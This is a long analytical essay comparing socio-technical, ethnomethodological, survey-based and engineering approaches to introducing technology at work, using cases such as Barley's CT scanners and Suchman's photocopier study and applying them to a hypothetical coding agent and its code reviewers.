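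Mumford used this approach from the 1960s onwards, mostly to help clerical staff reorganise their work around new computer systems for tasks such as invoicing and stock control. The people who would use a system took part in designing it. She regarded their participation as a democratic right, but many of her client companies accepted it because they knew little about computers and wanted to avoid failed systems and trouble with the unions.

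### Vague advice and reluctant managers

Critics can fairly complain that these principles leave the hard decisions open. Cherns tells designers to specify what is essential but doesn't explain how to recognise it. Mumford says designers should give people and technology equal weight "whenever possible", and admits that practitioners have interpreted joint optimisation in many ways.

Engineers can fill part of this gap. A hazard analysis of the coding agent would show that they must specify its access to the live database, but probably not the order in which people review its changes. The two approaches can still conflict. A programmer who corrects the agent's instructions on the spot deals with the problem where it arose, but she also changes a system that the engineers have already tested. The company might let her correct the meaning of an abbreviation but require new tests before anyone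 changes what the agent may edit.

Socio-technical design also depends on managers being willing to give up some control. AMED's *Sustainability of organisational change* quotes Trist recalling that the coal industry's Divisional Board "feared the power change" that more autonomous groups would bring. Negotiations over the composite system took a year, and Trist and colleagues thought the talks might have collapsed without support from higher management. Mumford reports that few of the companies that tried the approach had any long-term success with it. Managers thought bureaucracy was safer, and in the 1980s and 1990s many companies turned to cutting costs and staff.

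Every method needs managers' support, including the safety case, which a manager can undermine by cutting the time for reviews. But a safety case does not usually require the manager to hand over part of the job. Trist and colleagues argued that managers also gain from the change because they no longer spend their days on emergencies, though the supervisor whose post became unnecessary may not have gained. The company received the benefit, while the people who had to approve the change gave up some of their own work. This may help to explain why a more productive arrangement did not spread by itself.

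### One scanner in two hospitals

Later field researchers spent less time recommending ways to organise work and more time explaining how those ways of working develop. Stephen Barley's *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (1986; reprinted by Johnson, Langley and colleagues, 2007) examined two Massachusetts hospitals that were introducing computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images of the body. The hospitals had identical scanners but came to organise the work differently.

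Barley began watching before the CT scanners were in use and continued for almost nine months afterwards. With ordinary X-rays, technologists made the images and radiologists, the doctors who specialise in imaging, interpreted them, often with little need to talk. With CT, the two jobs overlapped because a technologist needed some idea of what the radiologist was looking for to produce a useful scan. Barley sorted their exchanges into "scripts", recurring patterns such as a technologist asking for directions or a radiologist taking over the controls. Unlike an ethnomethodologist, he used these patterns to explain how authority in the department changed.

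*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) starts its account of the scripts with the hospital Barley called Suburban. The hospital opened its CT unit with one radiologist and two technologists who knew the technology, and two technologists who did not. The technologists explained what they were doing and asked questions ahead of time, and the radiologist told them what he preferred and often why. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together.

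Then five radiologists without CT experience began taking turns in the unit. The technologists now knew more about the images than some of the doctors did. They corrected the doctors' mistakes indirectly, trying to teach without appearing to. Sometimes a doctor asked a technologist whether a scan showed disease. One technologist told Barley nervously, "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job." Some doctors blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. To avoid these encounters, the doctors withdrew to their office and left the technologists to make most of the routine decisions.

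Barley's other hospital, Urban, started with two radiologists who knew about CT and eight technologists who had never used it. The doctors gave orders, usually without explaining them. They also contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The technologists could see no method in the instructions, so they kept asking for more, and the doctors concluded that the technologists were not trying to learn. After four weeks the doctors decided to stay in their office to encourage the technologists to work independently. The technologists followed them there with questions and got sarcastic answers, and two weeks later the doctors came back.

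On day 105, Urban moved out the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent and brought in radiologists without CT experience. The radiologists' arrival began a collaboration between doctors and technologists, whereas inexperienced doctors had ended the one at Suburban. Doctors asked technologists for technical advice, and the two groups gave each other directions. Doctors remained in the room and kept more of their traditional authority than those at Suburban did.

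Barley described Suburban as the more decentralised department, because its technologists made more of the decisions. This sounds like the autonomy the Tavistock researchers had admired among the miners, but the technologists gained it because doctors were avoiding them, and each group lost the chance to learn from the other. A designer who measured success only by how many decisions the technologists made would have preferred Suburban, even though its doctors and technologists had stopped talking to each other.

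### An engineering model of the hospitals

Barley suspected that the distribution of expertise explained the difference, but he did not work out how. Black and colleagues tried to do so with system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities build up and affect one another over time. Jay Forrester, an engineer who had worked on the computer for the SAGE air-defence system, developed the method at MIT in the 1950s. Black and colleagues took the relationships for their model from the ethnography and expressed them in engineers' mathematics that a computer could run.

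The model's four main quantities are stocks, which are amounts that build up over time. Doctors and technologists each have a stock of operating knowledge (skill in running the scanner) and a stock of diagnostic knowledge (skill in interpreting its images). A value of 0 means that a group has none of that knowledge, and 1 means that it has all of it.

Let *D* be the doctors' operating knowledge and *T* the technologists'. The model has technologists carry out every procedure they know, even if the doctors know it too. Doctors carry out the procedures that only they know. The groups divide the procedures that neither knows, and the doctors' share of these, *φ*, rises as their lead in knowledge grows. The technologists' share of all decisions is therefore

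*T* + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *D*)(1 − *T*)

The first term covers what they already know, and the second covers the new procedures that they get to try. Technologists learn in proportion to the gap between the decisions they make and what they know, so their rate of learning is

(1 − *φ*)(1 − *D*)(1 − *T*) / *τ*

where *τ* is the time it takes to build up operating knowledge. In other words, technologists learn only from the new procedures that doctors let them try.

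Black and colleagues estimated from Barley's descriptions that doctors at both hospitals began with *D* = 0.5. They set *T* at 0.3 for Suburban, where half of the technologists had experience, and at 0.1 for Urban. At Urban, 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of the procedures were unknown to both groups, compared with 35% at Suburban. Urban's technologists therefore had more left to learn, but its doctors knew five times as much as the technologists and took on most of the new procedures themselves.

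These rules create reinforcing loops, in which a change leads to more of the same. When doctors know more, they do more of the new work, so they learn more and extend their lead. The same loop can favor the technologists instead. There are also balancing loops, which slow a change down. For example, learning slows as less is left to learn.

Operating knowledge explains Urban's early months, but explaining why doctors left the room at Suburban requires diagnostic knowledge. In the model, doctors and technologists learn to interpret CT images only when doctors are present at scans. If technologists know something about the images that the doctors do not, doctors risk a role reversal, in which they have to ask a technologist about disease. Even a small risk makes doctors attend scans much less often, and then both groups learn more slowly.

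This explains why the same staffing change had opposite effects. Suburban's technologists had spent three weeks learning about the images from an experienced radiologist, so they knew enough to embarrass the new doctors. Urban's technologists had learned too little to threaten anyone, so the new doctors stayed and learned alongside them.

Black and colleagues then ran the model with other starting levels of expertise. The table gives what they called total practical knowledge after nine simulated months, as a percentage of the maximum. This measure combines technologists' skill in operating the scanner with doctors' skill in interpreting its images.

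| Doctors' CT expertise at the start | Technologists start low | Technologists start medium | Technologists start high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| Medium | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| High | 55% | 81% | 96% |

Knowledge ends up highest when the groups start with similar levels of expertise. Black and colleagues conclude that hospitals would benefit from a new technology fastest if expertise were balanced between the occupations. A hospital that hires expert doctors and leaves its technologists untrained may end up with less usable knowledge than one where everybody is a beginner. A hospital that cannot hire a balanced team could train the groups together, as some hospitals did for less invasive forms of surgery.

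The figure of 99% for two groups of beginners is questionable because the model assumes that people learn correctly by doing the work, and two inexperienced groups could just as well teach each other mistakes. Barley had no data on the quality of diagnoses, so the "benefits" are simulated knowledge, not better care. Taken literally, the learning equation can also reduce a group's skill when the group makes fewer decisions than it knows how to make, although Black and colleagues meant to leave out forgetting.

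They built the model from the same two hospitals whose history it reproduces, so the match shows that their explanation is consistent but does not test it elsewhere. They also limit the model to workplaces where one occupation has clear authority over another and can decide who does the work. Within those limits, the model is much more specific than advice to give workers more say. The software company could use it to explore what happens if junior programmers master the agent before senior ones do. According to the model, the senior programmers might avoid working with the agent so they don't have to ask their juniors for help.

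### From surgical robots to AI co-workers

Matthew Beane found a related problem among trainee surgeons. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he spent two years comparing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites and also interviewed surgeons and trainees at leading teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees help and gradually take on more. A surgical robot let the senior surgeon do most of the operation alone from a console, so trainees often had little to do except watch.

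Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot. They specialised in it early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed outside the operating room, and practised on patients with less supervision than the rules required. The hospitals still ran their official training, but much of the learning had moved to places where nobody was checking it. These robots reproduced a surgeon's hand movements and were not AI, but an AI agent that takes over the small repairs could take away beginners' share of the work in the same way. Beginners might then not learn the skills, which is a different problem from experienced staff losing skills they already have.

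Recent research on AI relies more on what people report about their work. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues from Microsoft and two universities interviewed 22 Microsoft employees about the best and worst co-workers and AI tools they had known. They used the interviews to list 75 qualities, grouped under benevolence, ability, cooperativeness and integrity. They then surveyed 1,534 employees, of whom 732 rated the qualities for a human co-worker and 802 rated them for an AI.

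The employees disagreed about whether an AI should be warm, take initiative or own the outcomes of its work. These questions are partly about how the AI's role relates to other people's roles. An AI that takes initiative may start work nobody asked for, and somebody has to be able to refuse that work. If some members of a team expect the AI to own an outcome and others expect a person to, each group may assume checking the work is somebody else's job.

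The study covers many more people than Barley could have watched, but it has no observations from before AI arrived, so it cannot show how roles changed. All the participants worked for one technology company, which also sells AI. The interviewees were volunteers, and different employees rated humans and AI, so the survey does not show how any one person weighs the two. It also measures what people say they value, which may be a poor guide to what they do. If Barley had given Suburban's radiologists a questionnaire, they might well have said that they wanted knowledgeable technologists, even though they left the room because of the technologists' knowledge.

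The interviews and survey reveal more about what happens when one person passes AI-assisted work to another. Choudhuri and colleagues used them to describe an "AI work etiquette", the obligations that coworkers expect of one another when preparing, sharing and taking responsibility for such work. They also cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers said they had received poor AI-generated work from others, which took them an estimated 3.4 hours a month to deal with. The fillers on the conventional coal face similarly complained that the cuttermen's quick work left them with more to do.

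An engineer might treat this as an interface problem and require everyone to state when they have used AI and what they have checked. But other research that Choudhuri and colleagues review found that people trust colleagues less, and think them less competent, when those colleagues disclose using AI. Employees would therefore have a reason to ignore the rule unless managers also changed how people judge those who follow it.

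## What ethnomethodology studies and how it does so

Suppose the software company does make programmers state when they have used AI and what they have checked. A programmer writes "AI-assisted, checked" above a change to the billing code. He may have read every line, or he may only have run the tests, and his reviewer has to decide which he means. She judges from what she knows of him, the size of the change, and when he sent it, which was ten to six on a Friday. An organisational researcher would ask how the new rule affected trust between them. An ethnomethodologist would study how the programmer used the note to make his checking visible to her, and how she worked out what "checked" meant.

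### Garfinkel's main ideas

Harold Garfinkel called an action **accountable** when people do it in a way that lets others see and describe what they are doing. A man who remembers in the street that he has left his keys at home will often stop, pat his pockets and frown before he turns round, so that strangers can see he has forgotten something. If he turned round without doing this, they might wonder about him. Engineers use the word differently when they hold a supplier accountable for a burst valve, meaning that the supplier must answer for the failure.

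Much of what people say is also **indexical**, in that its meaning depends on the occasion. "The same again, please" gets a drink from a barman and a haircut from a barber. Garfinkel asked his students to write down ordinary conversations and, beside them, what the speakers understood. In one, a husband told his wife that their four-year-old son had put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She asked whether he had taken the boy to the record shop. Her question makes sense once we know that a parking meter implies a parked car and that the husband had stopped at the shop that day. Garfinkel then asked for fuller explanations, but each one contained something else that needed explaining, and the students complained that the task was impossible. In ordinary life, people stop explaining once they understand each other well enough to carry on.

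The same is true of instructions. "Fry the onions until soft" leaves the cook to decide how soft, and a longer recipe would leave her other things to decide. Ronald Amerine and Jack Bilmes watched eight-year-olds face this problem in a science lesson. The teacher had put out two identical pans of water. One child failed at the exercise with one pan, another succeeded with the other, and the class decided that the second pan was luckier. A later child succeeded with the "unlucky" pan, but soon nobody would use it. The written instructions did not mention luck, the colour of the children's shoes, or most other things that might have mattered. Adults know which of these to ignore because they have done similar things before.

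People teaching face to face can rely on more than the instructions. Julie Burke compared ways of telling someone how to assemble a toy water pump. Instructors who were in the room gave short descriptions and then watched to see whether the learner needed more. When they had to write or tape-record the instructions in advance, they tended to over-explain, apparently to forestall every possible difficulty. Whether the two people could respond to each other made more difference than whether the instructions were spoken or written.

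Garfinkel's **breaching experiments** broke everyday expectations to show that they existed. In the best known, students behaved like polite lodgers in their own family homes for up to an hour. They spoke only when spoken to and asked permission before taking food from the refrigerator. Their families were bewildered or angry, and many looked for a reason, such as illness or overwork. The students had been courteous, so their families must have expected more than good manners. Garfinkel offered these exercises as aids to the imagination, not as tests of a hypothesis. They show that people notice such breaches and demand an explanation, but they do not measure how strong or widely shared any expectation is.

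### Why a clinic kept bad records

Garfinkel used these ideas to explain a practical failure in his own research. He and his colleagues wanted to know how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. Two graduate students went through more than 1,500 of the clinic's folders and copied the relevant facts onto a coding sheet, but much of the information was missing. In a 1967 chapter on "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records, Garfinkel argued that the staff had sensible reasons for what they wrote and left out, and were not careless, as the gaps seemed to suggest.

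Some of the reasons concerned the time that record-keeping took. A receptionist can note a patient's age in a second, but taking a full employment history uses time that could go to the next patient. Researchers might want the history one day, but the staff could not know which facts those researchers would need. Staff were also writing about their own work, in a file that a superior might later use to judge it.

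Garfinkel's main reason was that the clinic's staff used a folder much like the papers behind a contract. If somebody later asked whether the clinic had treated a patient properly, staff could use the folder to put together an answer. A bank statement, by contrast, is meant to give any competent reader the same complete list of transactions. If a therapist wrote "will consider group treatment" in a folder, colleagues who knew the therapist, the patient and the length of the waiting list could tell whether this was a plan or a polite refusal. A more explicit note might have been easier for an outsider to code, but it would also have committed the therapist to something.

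The coding sheet's instructions did not settle every case, so the two students filled the gaps with what they already knew about how the clinic worked. The results therefore depended partly on the knowledge that the study was meant to produce.

For designers of information systems, an empty box on a form may be evidence about the work. If the clinic had made every box compulsory, its staff might well have entered whatever the system would accept. The same lesson applies if the software company gives its agent ten years of fault reports to learn from. A report that ends "fixed, same as last time" was clear to the three people who remembered the earlier repair, but it doesn't record what that repair was.

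Garfinkel explained why reasonable people kept such records, which is useful to know before trying to change them. His explanation does not show that the records were good. A new therapist could have misread a note that was clear to everyone else, and a patient might have been better off if the clinic had stated its reasons plainly.

Later researchers found something similar in British general practice, where doctors kept using paper record cards alongside the computers installed to replace them. In *Documents and professional practice*, Heath and Luff (2009) reverse Garfinkel's title to describe "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records. They open with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's remark that people who make general rules in advance suffer from a "relative ignorance of fact". Heath and Luff did not think poor software alone explained why the cards survived. Doctors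 wrote and read them during consultations in ways the computer did not support.

### What a survey of adoption can find out

Most research on whether people adopt a technology uses questionnaires. In the best-known model, Fred Davis's Technology Acceptance Model (1989), people use a system if they think that it will help them do their job (perceived usefulness) and that it will take little effort (perceived ease of use). Davis tested ten questions about each belief on 112 people at an IBM laboratory in Canada who had e-mail and a file editor. He then cut each set to six questions and gave them to 40 business students who had briefly tried two graphics programs.

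Among the IBM staff, reported use had a correlation of 0.63 with perceived usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. Squaring these figures shows that usefulness was associated with about 40% of the variation in reported use, and ease of use with about 20%. When Davis analysed both together, ease of use added little. He suggested that an easy system gets more use mainly because people find it more useful.

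Such surveys are valuable to a company choosing between two products. The company can question thousands of employees in a week, compare departments, and learn that it should spend money on making the agent more useful rather than making the screen more attractive. It could not learn any of this by watching six people work.

Davis measured use by asking people how much they used the system, but two people can give the same answer and mean different things. One programmer who answers "daily" may have the agent write a draft and then review it line by line, while another who also answers "daily" may approve whatever passes the tests. Their survey answers are identical, although only the first programmer checks the agent's work. A survey at Garfinkel's clinic would presumably have found that everybody used the folders, but not how they used them.

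People can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 experiment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced programmers carry out 246 tasks on software they knew well. For each task, they decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Afterwards the programmers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when allowed to use it. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to later ones, but the mistaken estimates are a reason to be cautious about questionnaires that ask people how much AI helps them.

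Becker and colleagues also recorded the programmers' screens and sorted the time into categories such as writing code, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. An ethnomethodologist would value the recordings but object to the categories, because a researcher who files two minutes under "reviewing" can skip describing what the programmer did that made it a review. Davis's survey can identify what predicts whether people use a technology, but not what using it consists of, which is what ethnomethodologists study. Their method has its own limit, since a close description of six reviewers doesn't show how many of the company's other reviewers work in the same way.

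### The difference from other fieldwork

Ethnography is the broader practice of spending time with a group and describing how its members live or work. An ethnographer can ask about anything about the group, including its beliefs, quarrels and pay, and may rely heavily on interviews. Ethnomethodologists often do ethnography, but they focus more narrowly on how people carry out an activity so that others can recognise what they are doing.

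In *On the Practical Availability of Work-Practice*, Crabtree refers to the "missing interactional what" in studies of organisations, a phrase Garfinkel credited to the sociologist Harvey Sacks. The usual illustration is research on dance-band musicians. A sociologist may report how the musicians find work, what they earn and what they think of their audiences without ever explaining how they play in time with each other, even though playing together is what makes them a band.

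In his study of the two hospitals, Stephen Barley noted when a technologist corrected a doctor without appearing to, and counted it as evidence that authority in the department was shifting. An ethnomethodologist would have wanted a recording of the correction, to examine how the technologist phrased it so that it could pass as a question and whether he waited for the doctor to hesitate. The recording would also help show whether she took it as a correction, and how he could tell. These details would describe a skill that Barley took for granted.

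But they would not explain why the same scanner led to different arrangements at Suburban and Urban. To explain that, Barley needed months of observation, a comparison between hospitals, and a theory of how repeated encounters turn into established roles. Many ethnomethodologists would not offer such a theory, because they regard "authority" as something that people in the room make visible to each other and are wary of using it to explain what those people do. As a result, their descriptions are very detailed but of limited use to a hospital manager who wants to know what will happen next year.

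### How to do a study

A researcher who wanted to study code review at the software company would start by learning to review code. Garfinkel held that researchers should be ordinarily competent at the activity they study, which he called the unique adequacy requirement. Somebody who cannot tell a careful review from a perfunctory one cannot describe how reviewers tell them apart. Mlynář and colleagues give two examples of researchers who went further and studied themselves. David Sudnow mastered the video game *Breakout* in the early 1980s and described how he did it, and Philippe Sormani assembled a kit sold as do-it-yourself AI and reported the problems he had following the manual.

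The requirement gets harder to meet as the work gets more specialised, and few sociologists can do a physicist's job. Garfinkel applied the requirement to physicists and mathematicians in the 1980s, in a manuscript and seminars that appear in *Harold Garfinkel*. A researcher who has become an expert may also stop noticing what a beginner would find strange.

The researcher then records the work as it happens, usually on video, with one view of the screen and another of the people. A colleague who doubts the analysis can check it against the recording. The camera may make people more careful than usual, which is a particular problem when studying careless approval.

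Researchers then make a transcript that records the words, who spoke over whom, the length of each silence, and where people looked and pointed. These details can change what an utterance does. For example, a colleague may take a "yes" after a two-second pause as closer to no.

The researcher looks for moments when people show each other how they have understood something. Suppose the reviewer asks, "Did you try this on the old accounts?" and the programmer replies, "Sorry, I'll do it now." His apology shows that he heard the question as a complaint. The researcher does not have to guess what the reviewer had in mind, because the programmer's reply is on the recording.

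The researcher checks this reading by looking at what she does next. If she says "thanks", she has accepted that she was asking him to do something. If she says "no, I was only wondering", she has corrected him, and the researcher learns that the question could be heard in two ways. Conversation analysts then collect many similar exchanges and pay particular attention to the ones that do not fit the pattern.

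This check gives the participants' understanding priority over the researcher's, which guards against reading things into the data. It can fail when people let a misunderstanding pass because correcting it would be embarrassing or slow, or when nobody notices the misunderstanding.

### Two people at a photocopier

Lucy Suchman applied the method to a machine in her study at Xerox. Customers had complained that a large new photocopier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about twenty hours in offices watching people use it for the first time. They were plainly confused, but she could not work out from her notes what had gone wrong, so she turned to video.

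By then the copier had a computerised help system. She filmed first-time users as they tried to follow it, and encouraged them to work in pairs. Two people doing a job that one could do alone have to keep telling each other what they think is happening, so the researcher can hear it too. She chose tasks that had given people trouble in offices and left the pairs to work through them.

The help system first asked what kind of copies the user wanted, then selected a plan for that job and showed its instructions a few at a time. It could not hear or see the users. Its sensors registered only a few events, such as a closed cover, a sheet in the document handler, or a choice on the screen. The last instruction in each display required one of these events, and the next display appeared when it occurred.

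The program did not simply count through the steps. For copying from a book, it could give the instruction to press Start only if four conditions held:

- the control panel was set;
- the document handler was up;
- the document cover was closed;
- the machine was ready.

Each time something changed, the program worked backwards from the end of the plan until it found a condition that did not hold, then displayed the instruction for meeting that condition. When one pair decided to redo a job at a smaller size, the program skipped the steps they had already done and went straight to Start. It kept no history and skipped those steps because the cover happened to be still closed, but it seemed to have remembered what they had done.

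Suchman laid out her transcripts in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what it then displayed, and the designer's reason for that response. The table shows two users working together who wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The machine had just displayed an instruction to put all the pages into the document handler.

| What the sensors missed | What they registered | What the machine did | The designer's reason |
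|---|---|---|---|
| The pair load only the first page and give no sign of having read the instruction | A document in the handler | Displayed the instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| One woman looks around the machine for a Start button, and her partner points to it on the screen | Someone selects Start | Made four copies and displayed the instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
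| She asks, "So it made four of the first?", looks at the screen, says "Okay" and takes out page one | The handler is empty | Displayed the instruction to remove the copies | Only the copies are left to collect |
| Holding page two, she asks, "Does it say to put it in yet?", then puts it in | A document in the handler | Displayed the instruction to remove the originals again | Somebody has left an original behind |
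| She reads this out, and says that she has moved the original and put in the second one | Nothing new | Went on displaying the same instruction | The original is still there |

By the last line, the pair are waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program cannot continue until they take that page out.

The mistake happened in the first line, but nothing looked wrong. One page was enough to meet the condition that there be a document in the handler, so the next instruction appeared, and the pair took it as confirmation that they had done the right thing. Her question about "four of the first" makes the misunderstanding clear to anyone who knows the machine. She thought she had to copy the pages one at a time, as she would have done on older copiers. A colleague standing nearby would probably have corrected her at once. The screen showed only that the copies had been made, which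 was true on either understanding. When it later displayed an instruction to remove the original, she took it to mean that she should move page one out of the way for page two.

A designer could fix this case by adding a prompt that asks whether there are more pages. Suchman accepted that, but thought it left the general problem unsolved. An observer learned the pair's intention from their talk, but the machine had no access to that talk and would need a separate test for every such intention.

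Several pairs had a different problem when copying from a book. The instruction on the display was to slide the document cover to the left, but they mistook the whole book-copying unit for the cover and shut that instead. This lowered the document handler, so the program went back to the instruction to raise it. Some users first took this for the next step. One remarked that she had not slid anything to the left, she had "just banged it down", but they carried on. When they finally recognised the instruction, they could not tell whether to repeat the step or whether they had got something wrong, which is usually what a person means by repeating an instruction. If you had just undone a step, a person would hardly repeat the instruction without telling you why.

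Suchman filmed beginners using one machine for tasks she knew were difficult, so her study does not show how often people got stuck or how quickly they learned. She said she wanted beginners because their troubles reveal work that experienced users no longer notice. Engineers have disputed the general argument about plans and action that she drew from the study.

Unlike the copier, the coding agent can respond to what people type. If the woman at the copier had typed her question about the first page, a current language model would very likely have spotted the mistake. But the agent still has no access to what a programmer mutters to a colleague, or to the customer's phone call that prompted the change. A passed test can also work like the sheet in the handler, because it satisfies the condition for the next step whether or not the agent's repair is the one the programmer intended.

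### Garfinkel and the first chatbot

People also supply much of the meaning in a conversation with a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by using simple word-matching rules to turn users' statements into questions, yet some users felt that it understood them.

Garfinkel had already seen people do this without a program. He told students that they could discuss their personal problems with a counsellor in another room if they asked yes-or-no questions. The counsellor's answers were random, but the students found consistent advice in them. One student asked whether he should come to the college every evening to study, got a "no", and reported that the counsellor had advised him against it. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, students decided that the counsellor had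 learned more in the meantime and changed his mind, or had some deeper purpose.

Scholars have pieced together Garfinkel's unpublished research on ELIZA and similar programs from his archive. According to an account quoted by Mlynář and colleagues, he was interested in how these programs exploited the requirements of ordinary conversation. People normally assume that a reply answers what they have just said, and they look for an interpretation that fits. The chatbot's users had to do this work themselves, which made the exchange feel like a real conversation.

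The experiment shows that people can find good advice in random answers, so their sense that a machine has understood them is poor evidence that it has. It does not show that today's systems are only more fluent versions of ELIZA, since a coding agent can often repair a program, which random answers cannot do. The software company would do better to check whether the repair works.

### Fifty-three studies of AI

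Mlynář and colleagues reviewed 53 publications that applied these methods to AI between 1994 and the end of 2022, most of them by conversation analysts. They counted a technology as AI if it took a role that a person would normally have, such as driving, tutoring or answering the phone. Twenty-seven of the publications were about robots, 13 about voice systems such as Alexa, and nine about on-screen characters. Only two were about automated vehicles and two about text chatbots.

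The studies found that people bring habits from human conversation to a machine and then adjust them. Visitors were more likely to respond to a shop robot's greeting if the robot also returned their gaze. People who were talked over by a robot learned to wait longer before answering. Another study looked at telemarketers' calls to Lenny, a recording of a confused old man that plays a new line whenever the caller stops talking. The telemarketers stayed on the phone for just under ten minutes on average, because Lenny kept saying that he was happy to talk but had trouble hearing, which gave them reason to try again.

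Some of the findings matter for safety. When a robot interviewing older people for a health survey failed to understand an answer, the interviewees first repeated or rephrased it. If that did not work, some gave a different answer that would let the robot move on, and anyone reading the survey results would have seen only a completed questionnaire. In general, people were keener to resume the conversation than to clear up what had gone wrong. They also tended to assume that the machine had misheard them, even when it had registered the words correctly but failed to interpret them, so repeating themselves did not help.

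In Sweden, an automated shuttle bus braked sharply whenever another vehicle overtook it. The operators put a sign on the back asking drivers to keep their distance. After nine months on the same roads, the bus was still braking because drivers kept overtaking it as they would any slow vehicle. Drivers of cars with an autopilot adapted better, learning which situations the autopilot handled badly and taking over before the car reached them. These small studies of particular machines don't show what drivers in general will do, but they found behaviour that a test on an empty track would have missed.

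The review offers much less on work organisations. Its list of settings has entries for public places, households and real phone calls, but none for workplaces. A few of the people in the studies were at work, including the telemarketers and some preschool teachers with a robot in their classroom, but the researchers mainly studied how they dealt with the machine and did not follow what happened to the teachers' jobs. Researchers had also arranged most of the encounters. Only 11 of the publications used recordings of things that would have happened anyway, while 20 used experiments and 23 put a machine into an ordinary setting or recruited people to use one. One publication did both.

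Part of this gap comes from how Mlynář and colleagues chose their material. They left out software that uses AI without appearing to take anyone's place, such as a program that decides which cases reach a clerk's screen. They also excluded studies of the people who build AI, though they discuss some of these separately. In one, Suchman and Randall Trigg recorded two AI researchers working on a problem and traced how an everyday situation became first a written scenario and then code. The review also doesn't cover the many workplace studies of older technology, in places such as control rooms, which provide much of the field's knowledge of organisations.

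Its searches ended on 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The findings therefore come mostly from machines with fixed scripts and poor speech recognition. Some of the troubles they describe will be rarer with newer systems, but people may be just as willing to accept a plausible reply and move on. Mlynář and colleagues expected many more studies of chatbots based on large language models, in professional settings as well as at home.

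Large studies of generative AI at work in 2026 have tended to use the kind of evidence Davis used. Gallup asked employees whether AI had changed how they collaborate, and the Microsoft researchers asked them to rate the qualities of a good AI co-worker. A recording of one of those employees deciding whether to forward an AI-written page would cover only one person for a few minutes, but it would show what she read, what she skipped, and what she told the colleague who received it.

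## What each approach predicts for one deployment

The software company and its coding agent are imaginary, but real companies use similar arrangements. Stripe's *Minions* describes coding agents that the payments company built for its own engineers. An agent starts from a chat message and produces a finished change without further help, and engineers then review it. Stripe was merging over 1,000 of these changes a week, and over 1,300 by the time it published the second part of *Minions*.

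Suppose the imaginary company's agent also writes 1,000 changes a week. Statements here about what each side "would" do or expect are inferences from its general position. Claims that researchers have made themselves are attributed to them by name.

### How many faults reach customers

Say that 5% of the agent's changes are faulty and that reviewers catch 90% of the faulty ones. The number that reach customers is

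changes × fault rate × (1 − catch rate) = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 a week

The company then doubles the agent's output. This is realistic, since *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that set the same target and saw the load on each reviewer double. The result depends on what happens to the catch rate.

| | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Reach customers |
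|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Double the volume, catch rate still 90% | 2,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Double the volume, catch rate down to 70% | 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

If reviewers catch 70% of faults instead of 90%, the share they miss triples. To keep the number of missed faults at 5, they would have to catch 95% while handling twice as many changes. Reviewing 1,000 changes a week takes about 333 hours at twenty minutes each. If the company adds no reviewing time, reviewers will have ten minutes for each of the 2,000 changes.

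The company could easily misread its own records, because the rejection figures would look the same whether reviewers were catching a smaller share of faults or the agent had improved. In the bad case, reviewers reject 70 changes a week instead of 45, which the company might take as proof that they are doing their job. Rejections fall from 4.5% to 3.5% of all changes, but the same fall would occur if reviewers still caught 90% of faulty changes and only 3.9% of the agent's changes were faulty. About 8 faults a week would then reach customers, compared with 30 in the bad case.

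### The engineers' plan

Engineers would treat the catch rate as a figure to specify and test, like the pressure a valve must withstand. They might require reviewers to catch at least 90% of deliberately planted faults when given twenty minutes per change. They would also test reviewers at ten minutes per change. If reviewers then caught only 70%, the engineers would have forecast the 30 weekly faults before any customer saw one. The company could limit the agent to 1,000 changes, hire reviewers, or improve its automated tests.

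Engineers assume that the catch rate varies with conditions they can identify, measure and control.

They would also try to depend less on reviewers. Stripe runs its agents on machines that cannot reach live systems or the internet. Ordinary software, not the agent's judgement, ensures that every change goes through the required checks. Stripe runs a selection of its more than three million automated tests on each change. If some fail, the agent gets one more attempt. The engineer who started the agent then looks at the change before asking a colleague to review it. For the imaginary company, precautions like these would reduce the number of faulty changes that reach a reviewer and the harm done by those she misses. An STPA analysis would add the ways an approval could itself be unsafe.

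After launch, the engineers would keep planting faults in small monthly trials. In a trial with twenty planted faults, they should expect about two misses if the catch rate is 90% and about six if it is 70%. If the catch rate is 90% and misses are independent, six or more misses would happen in only about one trial in ninety. A trial of this size could therefore reveal a large fall in the catch rate, but probably not a drop to 85%.

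If an assumption in the safety case, such as the reviewing time, no longer held, the engineers would treat that as a warning even if no customer had complained. They would also worry if an agent gained access to new files, or if customers reported a kind of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

Reviewers who know about the trial may be more careful than usual, which would weaken it. The company could plant faults without announcing when, but it would have to make sure it removed them before release.

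### The socio-technical plan

Socio-technical researchers would expect the catch rate to change even if reviewers kept their twenty minutes. Before launch, they would watch people review for a few weeks, then plan the agent's tasks and the reviewing together, with the reviewers' help.

In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that managers' rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, and that nobody can fully design the social side of work from above. "A programmer must approve every change" is one such rule. He also warns that trusting an AI system too much can cause serious harm, while trusting it too little wastes its benefits.

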